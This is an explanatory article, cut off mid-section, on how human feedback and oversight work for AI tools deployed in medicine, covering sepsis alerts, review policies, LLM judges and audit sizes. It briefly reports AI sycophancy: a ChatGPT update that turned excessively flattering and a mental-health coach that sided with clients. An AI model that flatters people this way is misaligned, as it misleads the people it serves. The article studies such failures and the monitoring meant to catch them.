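# Human feedback on AI tools after deployment, in medicine and other regulated work

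## What human feedback on a working AI tool is

Human feedback on a working AI tool is the information people supply when they respond to what the tool produces in real use. For example, a radiologist corrects a sentence in a report that software drafted, a nurse dismisses an alert, or a bank analyst releases a payment that a fraud model had held back. Each response helps decide what happens in that case. It can also leave a record that someone later uses to change the tool, change how staff work with it, or decide whether to keep it.

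Deployment begins when a tool starts doing real work and includes the period of use that follows. Two organisations usually share responsibility for the tool during that time. The deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, uses it. The manufacturer makes it and, where the law requires, answers for it to a regulator. The nurse who dismisses the alert works for the deployer, while the people who can change the model itself often work for the manufacturer, so the nurse's response may have to pass from one organisation to the other before it changes anything.

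### Feedback before release and feedback in use

The phrase "human feedback" is better known from an earlier stage, when developers are still training a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A trained annotator sees a query with two candidate answers and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives answers a numerical score, and then train the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They usually link scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that if two answers score r₁ and r₂, annotators prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). If the scores are equal, annotators are equally likely to pick either answer,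 and if the first answer scores one point higher, they pick it about 73% of the time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this method as one part of a longer "post-training" process that starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of instructions and good responses.

Users give feedback under different conditions from annotators, who have two answers to compare and criteria to compare them by. A nurse, for example, has one alert to judge while looking after a patient and doing several other things, but also knows facts about the patient that no annotator could. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined how 32 generative AI products ask for feedback. They regard users' responses as a cheap source of information that is potentially more representative than annotators'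 judgments, but found that the products often hide the feedback controls, word them unclearly and give people little reason to respond.

Even so, developers sometimes use users' ratings in training. According to Frik and colleagues, OpenAI reported in 2025 that an update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and said one cause was a reward signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

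Feedback cannot directly change a locked model, whose parameters (the internal numbers set by training) stay fixed in use until a new version comes out. In its glossary, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) contrasts locked models with continual learning, where a model takes in new data through a defined process and may then answer the same input differently. Under the glossary's definition, a locked model must also give the same output every time for the same input. That requirement fits a risk score better than a chatbot, which can vary its wording even when its parameters are fixed.

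Feedback on a tool in use is either explicit or implicit. Explicit feedback is what people give on purpose, such as a rating or an error report. Implicit feedback is what others infer from users' behaviour, such as an edit, an ignored alert, or an override, which is a user's decision to reject or replace what the tool recommended. Some feedback could be classed as either. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, count corrections as explicit and reserve "implicit" for clicks, skips and time spent on a page. Edits count as implicit here because a doctor who rewrites a drafted letter is usually trying to fix the letter, not to inform anyone about the software.

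Explicit feedback is scarce. Sharma and colleagues cite a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, of which fewer than 4% contained any feedback, some of it as brief as "wrong". Implicit feedback is easier to gather but harder to use. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) mined chat logs for it in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Using the content of users' reactions improved a model's performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

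### Who sees the output, and when

How much feedback a tool generates depends on what role people have in handling its output. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) sorts hospital AI into four arrangements.

In silent mode, also called shadow mode, the tool runs on live cases and logs its outputs without showing them to users. With no user responses to collect, evaluators compare the outputs with what happened to the patients. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes a project in Britain's National Health Service that began this way and used the findings to help choose the tool's configuration and prepare its safety case.

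A human-in-the-loop arrangement has a person review each output before it takes effect. This produces the most detailed record of responses, including acceptances, edits, overrides and the time each review took. With a human on the loop, the tool acts first and people supervise through alarms, samples and audits, so feedback covers only the cases someone looked at. In the fourth arrangement, which Poursoltan and colleagues call automated, the tool does routine work at scale and passes certain kinds of case to staff. They do not treat the four as stages to move through, and write that for many uses, review of every output may remain the right arrangement in the long term.

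The FDA's glossary defines "human in the loop" differently, as machine learning in which people's repeated input improves the model. As the term is used here, a nurse who checks every alert is in the loop even if the results of those checks never reach the model.

### From a response to a change

A response matters beyond its own case only if someone (or some software) records it, someone interprets it, someone with authority decides what to do about it, and someone acts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a similar cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening.

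A count of how often users dismiss a tool's output supports very few conclusions. For software that grades prostate biopsies, *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (2026) recommends recording the model version, the tool's output, the pathologist's final diagnosis, whether the pathologist changed the diagnosis after seeing the output, and the reason for accepting or rejecting it. Without the version, nobody can tell later whether a run of complaints concerns the current model or the previous one.

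A dismissed alert may have been false, or it may have been correct but late. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* (2024) found that sepsis alerts in one children's intensive care unit fired more than twice as often as desirable, and often after bedside staff had already identified the illness. Routine respiratory treatments set off about 15% of the alerts. A nurse who closes an alert about a patient already being treated for sepsis has good reason to dismiss a true alert, but the click looks the same as one that dismisses a false alert.

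Approval is also hard to interpret. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that light editing may mean that a draft was accurate or that nobody checked it properly. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. When a person and a tool disagree, the person is not always right. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which language models extracted hospital quality measures from records, and human error accounted for nearly half of the discrepancies.

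Anyone interpreting feedback must also account for drift, a change over time in the tool's inputs, setting or accuracy. Locking a model does not prevent drift. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, observes that the patients, clinical practice, devices and coding systems around the model all change. Yet a drop in measured accuracy is weak evidence of drift, because a useful warning can also cause one. If staff act on a high risk score and prevent the predicted harm, the data will show a high score followed by no harm. Poursoltan and colleagues therefore want study designs that separate the effect of the intervention from a decline in the model, ideally by randomisation.

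In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, one radiologist decides alone to override a wrong output and changes the report. A clinical safety officer looks at the pattern across many cases, and a governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups. The clinical lead then suspends the tool for the affected uses and reports the problem to the vendor. The radiologist can justify the override from a single scan, but the committee needs evidence about scans in general, which is much harder to get from overrides.

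### Where the action can fall

| Where the action falls | Example | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| The case at hand | A radiologist rewrites a finding in a drafted report | One patient |
| The tool's settings or instructions | A committee raises an alert threshold; an engineer rewrites the prompt for drafting replies | Later cases at that deployer |
| Staff and their work | A hospital trains nurses on a recurrent error, or sends the alert to a different team | Later cases, through what people do with the same output |
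| The model's parameters | The manufacturer retrains the model on new data | Every site that installs the new version |
| Continued use | A clinical lead suspends the tool for one group of patients | All such cases until someone lifts the suspension |

A threshold is the score above which a tool raises an alert or takes an action. Moving it leaves the model's scores unchanged, whereas retraining changes how the model produces them. People often call both "improving the AI", but they require different evidence and usually different people. Retraining on users' overrides also raises its own disputes. The last row of the table is easy to neglect. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026) argues that institutions must be prepared to pause or withdraw tools that show no lasting value or burden staff disproportionately.

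The same responses can point to several of these places at once. Suppose radiologists keep deleting the same false finding from reports on scans made by one machine. Deleting it corrects those reports, but doesn't show whether the department should also stop using the tool on that machine's scans, warn its staff, ask the tool's manufacturer for a new version or switch the tool off.

### A worked example: the sepsis alert

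Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In a hypothetical hospital, software gives every patient a sepsis risk score and alerts a nurse when the score passes a threshold. Of 1,000 patients, 50 have sepsis. The threshold is low, so the software flags 200 patients, 40 of whom have sepsis.

The nurses therefore face 160 false alarms, and they dismiss many alerts. The software records each dismissal. A committee reads the log, takes the dismissals as a sign that the tool alerts too readily, and decides to raise the threshold. An engineer changes the setting. On another 1,000 patients with the same mix of illness, the tool now flags 100, of whom 33 have sepsis.

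| | Low threshold | Raised threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 40 | 33 |
| False alarms | 160 | 67 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 10 | 17 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 40/200 = 20% | 33/100 = 33% |
| Share of sepsis cases caught | 40/50 = 80% | 33/50 = 66% |

The alerts are now more likely to be correct, but the tool misses seven more patients with sepsis. The nurses' dismissals can't reveal those seven, because nurses can only dismiss alerts that appear. In the best case, where nurses dismiss every false alarm and nothing else, dismissals fall from 160 to 67, which looks like success. But a better tool that also raised 67 false alarms and still caught all 40 cases would get the same 67 dismissals, so the committee couldn't tell from the dismissals which of the two tools it had.

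To find the missing cases, the hospital has to look at patients who triggered no alert. It could compare scores with final diagnoses for everyone, or keep the old threshold running in silent mode beside the new one. It could also review a random sample of unflagged patients, though a small sample can mislead. After the change, 17 of the 900 unflagged patients have sepsis, and a random sample of 100 has about a 13% chance of including none of them.

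Evaluations have often included little evidence about patients the tool did not flag. *Sepsis Alerts in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review from 2020, included ten studies, only one of which had a comparison group of patients for whom the alert did not fire. A 2014 study, *Automated electronic medical record sepsis detection in the emergency department*, reported 795 alerts and nearly 300 confirmed cases but could not formally calculate the share of cases caught. Its random sample of patients without alerts contained no sepsis cases, which is encouraging but, for the reason just given, not proof.

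Michaels, Stanaj and colleagues, in *2024 SMFM Global Congress Abstracts*, checked for missed cases after a change much like the invented one. Their hospital system tightened the criteria of a rule-based sepsis alert for women giving birth, and the share of deliveries with an alert fell from 7.5% to 1.9%. Clinicians then reviewed the charts of deliveries with a recorded sepsis diagnosis and found no case that the alert had missed. Such a review can find missed cases, which a log of dismissals cannot, but only if someone made the diagnosis.

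If anything, the invented figures overstate how well such a tool performs. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied the second version of a sepsis model from Epic, a maker of health-record software, across 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch that share ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copies its neighbour's threshold may get very different alerts.

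Staff responses can also directly affect later alerts, because many hospitals let staff mute the alarm for some hours. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the same Epic model in silent mode and simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert. With the mute, the model's ability to tell higher-risk from lower-risk moments fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, probably because early false alarms silenced the alerts nearer the onset of sepsis.

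The committee's choice may still have been right. The new threshold removed 93 false alarms but missed seven more cases, which is about 13 fewer false alarms for each extra missed case. If tired nurses acted on only half of the 40 correct alerts under the old threshold, and now act on 30 of the 33 under the new one, the number of patients helped has risen from 20 to 30. To judge its choice, the committee would need to know what nurses did after each alert and which patients they would have recognised without one.

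There are five competing views on what an organisation should do with responses like these. The first is that a person should approve every output before it takes effect. The second is that people should review only a selection of outputs. The third is that the organisation should use staff feedback to adjust the tool's settings and the work around it, as the committee did. The fourth is that it should use overrides and corrections to train the model itself. The fifth is that feedback should change a tool only through formal approval, however strongly its users feel that something is wrong.

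## Two views on checking outputs: approve every one, or review a selection

Some people want staff to approve every output, and others want them to check only a selection. Both groups agree that AI tools make mistakes, but they disagree about how staff should spend their time catching them. Under selective review, staff read the outputs that look risky and a random sample of the rest, while most outputs take effect unread.

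### The case for approving every output

The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) sets out a "physician-in-the-loop" rule. It requires a licensed doctor, not just any user of the tool, to review every AI output before it affects a patient's care and to have the final say.

One reason to have a clinician approve every output is that the clinician may know things the record lacks. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen disputes the view that repeat prescriptions are clerical work. Whoever renews a prescription may have to judge whether the patient's condition has changed, whether blood tests are overdue, whether side effects have appeared and whether a newly added drug interacts with the old one. Some of that is in the record, but a side effect the patient mentioned only in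 passing may not be, and a tool that works from the record can't take it into account. Selective review offers little protection here, because software that picks out risky cases from the same record would miss the side effect too. The argument is weaker when the doctor also has only the record, as is often the case when the doctor has never met the patient.

Approval also comes early enough to prevent harm. A pharmacist who audits last month's renewals may find a dangerous one only after the patient has taken the drug. How much this matters depends on the action. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* distinguishes drafting orders for a clinician to approve from placing them, and argues that human oversight is most meaningful before actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences. On that reasoning, a hospital has a much better case for approving every chemotherapy order than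 for approving every appointment reminder.

The third reason is accountability. The World Medical Association holds that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment must always lie with the physician, though it wants developers and hospitals to carry a share. A doctor who has read and approved an output can explain why it suited that patient. If nobody read it, the hospital can at most explain why it trusted the tool in general. Not everyone thinks responsibility requires reading each output, however. In a diagram from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), the caption "Humans remain responsible" appears above all three arrangements, including one where AI acts with no human review.

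Utah may write a strict version of the approval rule into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation that the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published in November 2026. Under the draft, a review is "meaningful" only if a licensed clinician evaluates the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches the patient, and has the authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample or checking afterwards would not count. The draft also rules out confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete, and any arrangement in which the output goes ahead unless the clinician stops it. A review would not count either if a heavy workload, a lack of time or missing information prevented the clinician from judging the output properly.

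That last exclusion means the rule takes a lot of staff time. If a proper check takes two minutes, a clinician who does nothing else can check 240 outputs in an eight-hour day, so a tool that produces 1,000 a day needs five such clinicians. A hospital that can't spare them has to use the tool less. Supporters of approving every output can accept this, because they think an output that nobody has time to read should not reach a patient. But they then have to count the patients who go without the tool's help as a drawback of the rule.

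### Where case-by-case approval ends

An AI tool that "assists the doctor" could be anything from a search box to software that has already written the prescription. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a five-level scale to distinguish such cases. The right-hand column below applies the scale to a hypothetical tool for repeat prescriptions.

| Level | Name | What a prescription tool would do |
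|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Show when the patient last received the drug |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommend renewing it |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare the prescription and hold it until a doctor approves it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Renew drugs on an agreed list by itself and refer other requests to a doctor |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manage the treatment over time, changing doses and follow-up as the patient's condition changes |

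Case-by-case approval ends between A2 and A3, at what Liu and Liu call the delegation boundary. At A2, a person must authorise each action before its release, and the authorisation must be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A doctor who approves fifty renewals with one click, without opening them, hardly meets that standard. At A3, the tool may act without anyone authorising the individual case. People still decide which drugs are on the list and when the tool must stop, but they do so in advance, for a whole class of patients.

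The level applies to a task and an action in a particular workflow, so one product can be at A1 when it suggests a new drug and at A3 when it renews an old one. Liu and Liu propose that each deployer write down what the tool may do and under which conditions, link that permission to evidence from the place of use, and reduce or withdraw it when the conditions are no longer met. They regard greater autonomy as optional, since A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task. Their scale classifies tools but does not show that any tool is safe at its level. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026) likewise treats the move from advice to delegated execution as the critical step.

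In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic can evaluate clinical information and legally issue routine refills for patients with chronic conditions, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. The pilot runs under a temporary agreement with the state. Nonalgorithmic reports that, under the new draft, such an agreement would be the only way to operate a system that acts before a clinician's review or without one.

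Professional bodies also leave some room for AI to act alone. The World Medical Association accepts that AI may perform specific, well-defined tasks independently, provided people remain accountable. That is hard to reconcile with its demand that a doctor review all outputs. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA* that the American Medical Association's framework for agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) grants a tool clinical authority only on the basis of evidence. If evidence can justify letting a tool act alone, the two views disagree about what evidence is enough and what people should keep checking afterwards.

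### The case for reviewing a selection

The simplest argument for selective review is the volume of outputs. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that one vendor's software drafts notes for more than a million medical encounters a week. Supporters of selective review add that reviewers grow less attentive as errors become rarer, so reviewers who must approve everything may sign without much scrutiny. If both points hold, a clinician does more good by spending an hour on thirty doubtful cases than on thirty typical ones.

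An organisation that reviews only some cases can select them before or after the AI tool acts. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose selecting beforehand, with the AI deciding alone for a defined subset of patients and supporting the clinician with the rest. Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with more than 25,000 mental health clinicians, does more of its selecting afterwards. It runs an AI coach that clients can talk to between therapy sessions. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) describe how the company oversaw 352,649 conversations in about ten months. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 29,000 hours. Approving each reply before the client saw it would be harder still, because a clinician would have to be available whenever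 a client wanted to talk.

The company's first layer of oversight is a set of limits. Clinical psychologists wrote instructions for the tool to act as a coach rather than a therapist. It may help a client practise skills from established therapies, but may not diagnose, recommend medication, change a treatment plan, guide someone through trauma or handle a crisis. When a client asks for any of these, it refers them to their own clinician or to other help. The company tests each new version in simulated conversations before releasing it. In one, an imaginary client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals that they are taking more than the prescribed dose of a medicine. Staff and an outside security firm also try to trick the tool into breaking its limits.

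The second layer sends each of the client's messages to two language models at once during the conversation. One writes the coach's reply, and the other checks for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, domestic violence or a medical emergency. If it finds none, the client receives the reply. If it finds a less serious concern, the software asks about the client's safety and suggests where to find support. If the concern is serious, the software pauses the conversation, shows crisis contacts and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether the client may use the coach again. Therapists can also read their clients' conversations and switch the tool off.

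Clinicians do most of their reviewing in the third layer, after the conversation. Another language model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Psychologists and social workers then read a selection. They give priority to conversations in which the safety system intervened, and read a larger share of the low-scoring and unusually long ones. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations to find problems the automated checks missed. They report their findings to meetings of clinicians and engineers, who can change the instructions, the safety thresholds or the scoring.

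Scult and colleagues report two changes that came out of this review. Reviewers noticed that the safety system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services when nothing in the conversation called for it. The company adjusted the thresholds, and later evaluation found fewer needless interruptions with no loss in detecting real danger. The paper gives no numbers for either. The lack of any loss in detection is harder to establish because, as with the sepsis alert, missed cases leave no record of their own.

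The other change concerned sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. When clients described conflicts with other people, the coach tended to take the client's side instead of helping them consider their own part in it. Reviewers traced part of the problem to how much earlier conversation the model could draw on. Over many turns, it adopted more and more of the client's account. Engineers shortened that memory, and the coach's scores for avoiding sycophancy improved. This is good evidence that selective review can find patterns that are hard to see in a single reply. A clinician who approved the replies one at a time might have passed them all, because each sympathetic reply may look reasonable on its own. An organisation that approves every output could also look for patterns, however.

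Clinicians confirmed low quality about four times as often in conversations that the company's automated scorer had flagged as in the others. The flag is therefore useful, but how useful depends heavily on the share of conversations it marks, which Scult and colleagues do not report. If the scorer flags a fraction f of all conversations, the flagged group contains 4f/(1 + 3f) of the poor ones. That is 31% when the scorer flags 10% of conversations, and half when it flags 20%. If it flags fewer than 20%, most of the poor conversations are among those it passed, and the random sample is the only part of the third layer designed to find them.

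All five authors have ties to Grow Therapy: three are employees, one advises the company and one is working with it on research. The study had no comparison group of clients without the coach, or of clients for whom a clinician approved the coach's replies. Automated scoring found that clients' language became more positive or hopeful in 61.9% of conversations, but people often feel better after talking for a while, so it's unclear how much of the change was due to the coach. The paper shows that a company can run selective review on a large scale and learn from it, but it remains unknown whether clients are safer than they would be under another arrangement.

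### Estimating which outputs to doubt

Selective review depends on knowing which outputs to doubt, and hospitals often can't inspect the inner workings of the products they buy. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) describe a monitor they built at Stanford that needs only the product's answer. Their Ensemble Monitoring Model consists of five separate models, trained on scans from a public collection to do the same job as the product, detecting bleeding on CT scans of the head. The monitor measures agreement as the percentage of the five models whose answers match the product's, so two matches give 40%. High agreement gives the radiologist more reason to trust the product on that scan, and low agreement is a reason to look again.

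The researchers tested the monitor on 2,919 scans with an FDA-cleared bleed detector.

| | Detector right | Detector wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models matched the detector | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one model differed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

The detector was wrong less often when all five other models agreed with it, on 9% of those scans compared with 20% of scans overall. These rates would differ in ordinary use, because 45% of the scans in this collection showed a bleed, compared with about 17% at the researchers' own hospital. The 138 errors in the top row are the dangerous ones, because the monitor would have signaled to the radiologist to be more confident. In 117 of them, all six models missed a bleed. Most of the 138 involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding, and adding more models of the same kind may not help with scans that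 are hard for all of them.

Fang and colleagues then calculated what would happen if radiologists took a second look whenever agreement was low. They flagged a "bleed" answer if no more than two of the five models matched it, and a "no bleed" answer only if none did. In the next table, the gain is the relative rise in accuracy over the detector alone, and a false alarm is a flagged scan that the detector had read correctly.

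| Share of scans with a bleed | "Bleed" answers: gain / false alarms | "No bleed" answers: gain / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% / 0.89% | 3.4% / 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% / 0.45% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% / 0.14% | 0.41% / 1.4% |

Where bleeds are rare, more of the detector's "bleed" answers are wrong, so checking the doubtful ones helps a great deal. Its "no bleed" answers are nearly all right, so most second looks at those find nothing. Fang and colleagues judge that these false alarms outweigh the gain. That is debatable, because at 5% prevalence the figures amount to roughly four extra bleeds found for every 14 unnecessary second looks, and a radiologist might well think that catching a missed brain bleed justifies three or four extra looks.

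All these gains assume that radiologists correct every flagged error, which they would not always do in practice. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* by Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), adds that the monitor's performance varied with patients' sex, age and race, probably because some groups were too rare in the training data or differed from the patients in the test. A hospital that used the monitor to choose which scans to review could therefore protect some groups of patients less than others.

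In the design that Fang and colleagues tested, a radiologist still reads every scan, and the monitor affects only how much effort the radiologist puts into each one. A hospital could adopt it and still approve every output. Leaving scans with full agreement unread would be a much bigger step, and the 117 missed bleeds are a strong argument against it.

### Why an LLM judge needs checking too

The bleed detector gives a yes or a no, which can be compared with another model's answer. A drafted note or a coaching conversation has no single correct version, so organisations increasingly use an LLM judge, such as Grow Therapy's scorer. This is a large language model that scores another AI system's outputs, usually against written criteria. A judge can cover every output, which clinicians can't. But when its scores determine which outputs clinicians read, a type of error it misses may reach them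 only by chance.

Judges are especially poor at detecting omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of a visit note that leaves out the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the criteria don't mention follow-up instructions, the judge may pass the note. Even with that criterion added, it may still miss the omission. In one study they cite, eight judge designs did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with one fact removed. In another, on decision support for children's care, judges asked for only a pass or fail passed 89% to 100% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe.

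A judge can agree with clinicians on most outputs and still miss every unsafe one. In an example constructed by Abou Mrad and colleagues, a judge and a group of clinicians each label 100 notes as safe or unsafe. The judge passes five notes that the clinicians call unsafe and fails five that they call safe, so agreement is 90%. If the clinicians found 50 unsafe notes, the judge caught 45 of them, but if they found only five, it caught none. The second case is more realistic because serious errors are usually rare. Anyone choosing a judge should therefore ask how many outputs were unsafe and what share of them it caught.

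A judge that has passed one test still needs to be retested, because a vendor may update the model behind it without renaming the product, and small changes in its instructions can have large effects. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial note-writing tools in which rewording the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors that it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. An organisation can detect some changes in the judge by having it score the same old cases again at intervals. But rescoring old cases won't detect whether the clinic has begun to see different patients or the tool has begun to make a new kind of mistake, so clinicians also have to label fresh cases, including outputs that the judge passed. They should do so without seeing the judge's score, which could sway them.

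Many researchers skip even the initial check. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used LLM judges, and 13 of those studies had no validation by human experts. They also warn that the evidence on LLM judges is still new and that much of it comes from preprints.

Fresh labels become more important once an organisation uses the judge's scores to improve the tool. If engineers try twenty versions of an instruction and keep the one with the highest score, they may be choosing the version whose mistakes the judge misses. Abou Mrad and colleagues want clinicians to compare the new version with the old on cases that weren't used to choose it, without knowing which version is which. Grow Therapy partly meets this standard. It compares its judge's scores with human ratings on a sample of conversations, and tests new instructions against current ones with real clients.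 The measures in those tests include quality scores and changes in clients' sentiment, but Scult and colleagues don't describe a blinded comparison by clinicians. They also don't say whether clinicians or the automated scorer measured the improvement in sycophancy.

### How many cases a random audit needs

A random audit is the main safeguard against errors that automated checks don't recognise, and a larger audit is more likely to find rare errors. If an error occurs in a proportion p of cases, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, (1 − p)ⁿ must be 5% or lower, so n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), or about 3/p.

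| How often the error occurs | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

An audit of 299 cases that finds no instance of a given error is good evidence that the error occurs in fewer than 1 case in 100. But an audit of this size would miss an error that occurs in 1 case in 1,000 about three times out of four. If the audit finds exactly one instance, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 54.

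The table also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they notice only half, they need 598 cases instead of 299. Errors that affect one group of patients are even harder to find. Suppose a tenth of patients belong to a group in which the tool makes a certain mistake in 1 of every 100 cases. A random sample of 299 patients will include about 30 from that group, which gives roughly a one in four chance of seeing the mistake. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that averages over all patients can hide such errors. To protect the group properly, the hospital has to draw a separate sample from it.

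The sample size needed to find an error depends on how rare the error is and hardly at all on how many outputs the tool produces, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. This is the best statistical argument for selective review. Grow Therapy would need to read 2,995 conversations, less than 1% of its total, to have a good chance of seeing an error that occurs in 1 in 1,000. If the number of conversations doubled, it would still need to read only 2,995, but approving every reply would take twice as much work.

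But an error of that frequency would have occurred in about 350 of the company's conversations. If reviewers read a random 1% of conversations as they took place, nearly 300,000 conversations would pass before they had read 2,995, and about 300 clients would have encountered the error by then. That may be tolerable if the coach was a little too agreeable, but clearly not if it encouraged someone to stop taking their medication. The company has to rely on its limits and its second model to prevent such a reply. Where no automated check can do that reliably, the case for having a person approve each output remains strong.

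### Tying each measure to an action

An audit that finds an error helps only if someone acts on it. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework that Stanford Health Care, the university's hospital system, uses to address this. The framework covers system integrity, performance and impact. System integrity is whether the software is running and whether changes to other hospital systems have disrupted it. Performance is whether its outputs remain accurate as medical practice and the incoming data change. Impact is whether it still benefits patients and clinicians, which a tool can stop doing even when it works as designed. For each tool, staff write a plan that specifies the measures, when someone will review them, who must act if they change and what that person should do.

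For a bleed detector, such a plan might have a radiologist reread 299 randomly chosen "no bleed" scans every quarter. If more than a set number show bleeding, the head of radiology must stop using the tool to prioritise scans until the manufacturer has explained the errors. Agreeing on that number in advance matters because someone may dismiss a bad result as chance. Dolin and colleagues propose a formal version, in which the hospital first decides how large a fall in performance it can tolerate, τ. It then tests whether M₀ − M₁ is greater than τ, where M₀ is performance before deployment and M₁ is performance now, using a method with a known rate of false alarms. They concede that the correct answers needed for such a test are often late, expensive or unavailable. They also cite a review that found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

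*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review of research on deployed clinical AI, reports that monitoring was more useful where it led to a definite correction, such as changing which cases go to the tool, arranging a second reading or replacing the model. Most of this work takes people and money, and Keyes and colleagues list the effort and cost among the obstacles for health systems with limited resources.

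For a small clinic, an audit can require so many letters that reviewing a selection saves very little work. If the clinic's software drafts 40 letters a week, staff would have to read every letter for seven and a half weeks to complete a single audit of 299. At that volume, the clinic may as well have the doctor read each letter before it goes out.

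## The view that staff feedback should adjust the tool and the work around it

According to a third view, most failures of AI tools in use can be fixed without retraining the model. The organisation can move a threshold, rewrite the tool's instructions, show an alert earlier or on a different screen, or ask staff to change a habit. People who hold this view think that tools usually fail because they fit the workplace badly, and that a better model would often fail in the same way. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that the main bottleneck in health AI is now putting models into practice, rather than making better ones.

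Adjustments are also quick to make and easy to undo. A hospital can rewrite an instruction in an afternoon, try it in one clinic and restore the old wording if nurses complain. Retraining takes data, computing power and a new round of testing, and a hospital that bought its tool usually has to wait for the manufacturer to do it. Das, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare*, would let clinicians adjust a model's inputs, settings such as its threshold, or its output before anyone acts on it, without changing the model that its makers validated. They warn that a badly chosen setting can suppress important alerts, and that untracked changes can leave the tool working in a way that nobody has tested. They therefore want limits on how far clinicians can move a setting, and a log of every change.

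Few researchers have studied this kind of adjustment. Das and colleagues searched two databases for healthcare studies, published from 2020 to mid-2025, in which experts could influence an AI tool after deployment. Of 3,012 different papers, 15 met their criteria. Five of these retrained the model on experts' feedback and ten let clinicians override its output. Their review recommends letting clinicians adjust the tool without retraining it, but none of the 15 studies did this. At least half of the 15 used stored data, such as public collections of chest X-rays, so "after deployment" describes them only loosely. The count probably understates how often hospitals make such adjustments, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "human in the loop" and "explainable AI". A hospital that rewords an alert after complaints may not publish a paper about it, and would be unlikely to use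 those terms if it did.

### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has trained for three years and then spent a year as a supervised intern. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a large language model to read the officer's notes during a visit and point out possible mistakes. The model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose product that Penda did not retrain. Penda changed only the instructions, the software around the model and the way its staff worked, so its experience is directly relevant to this view.

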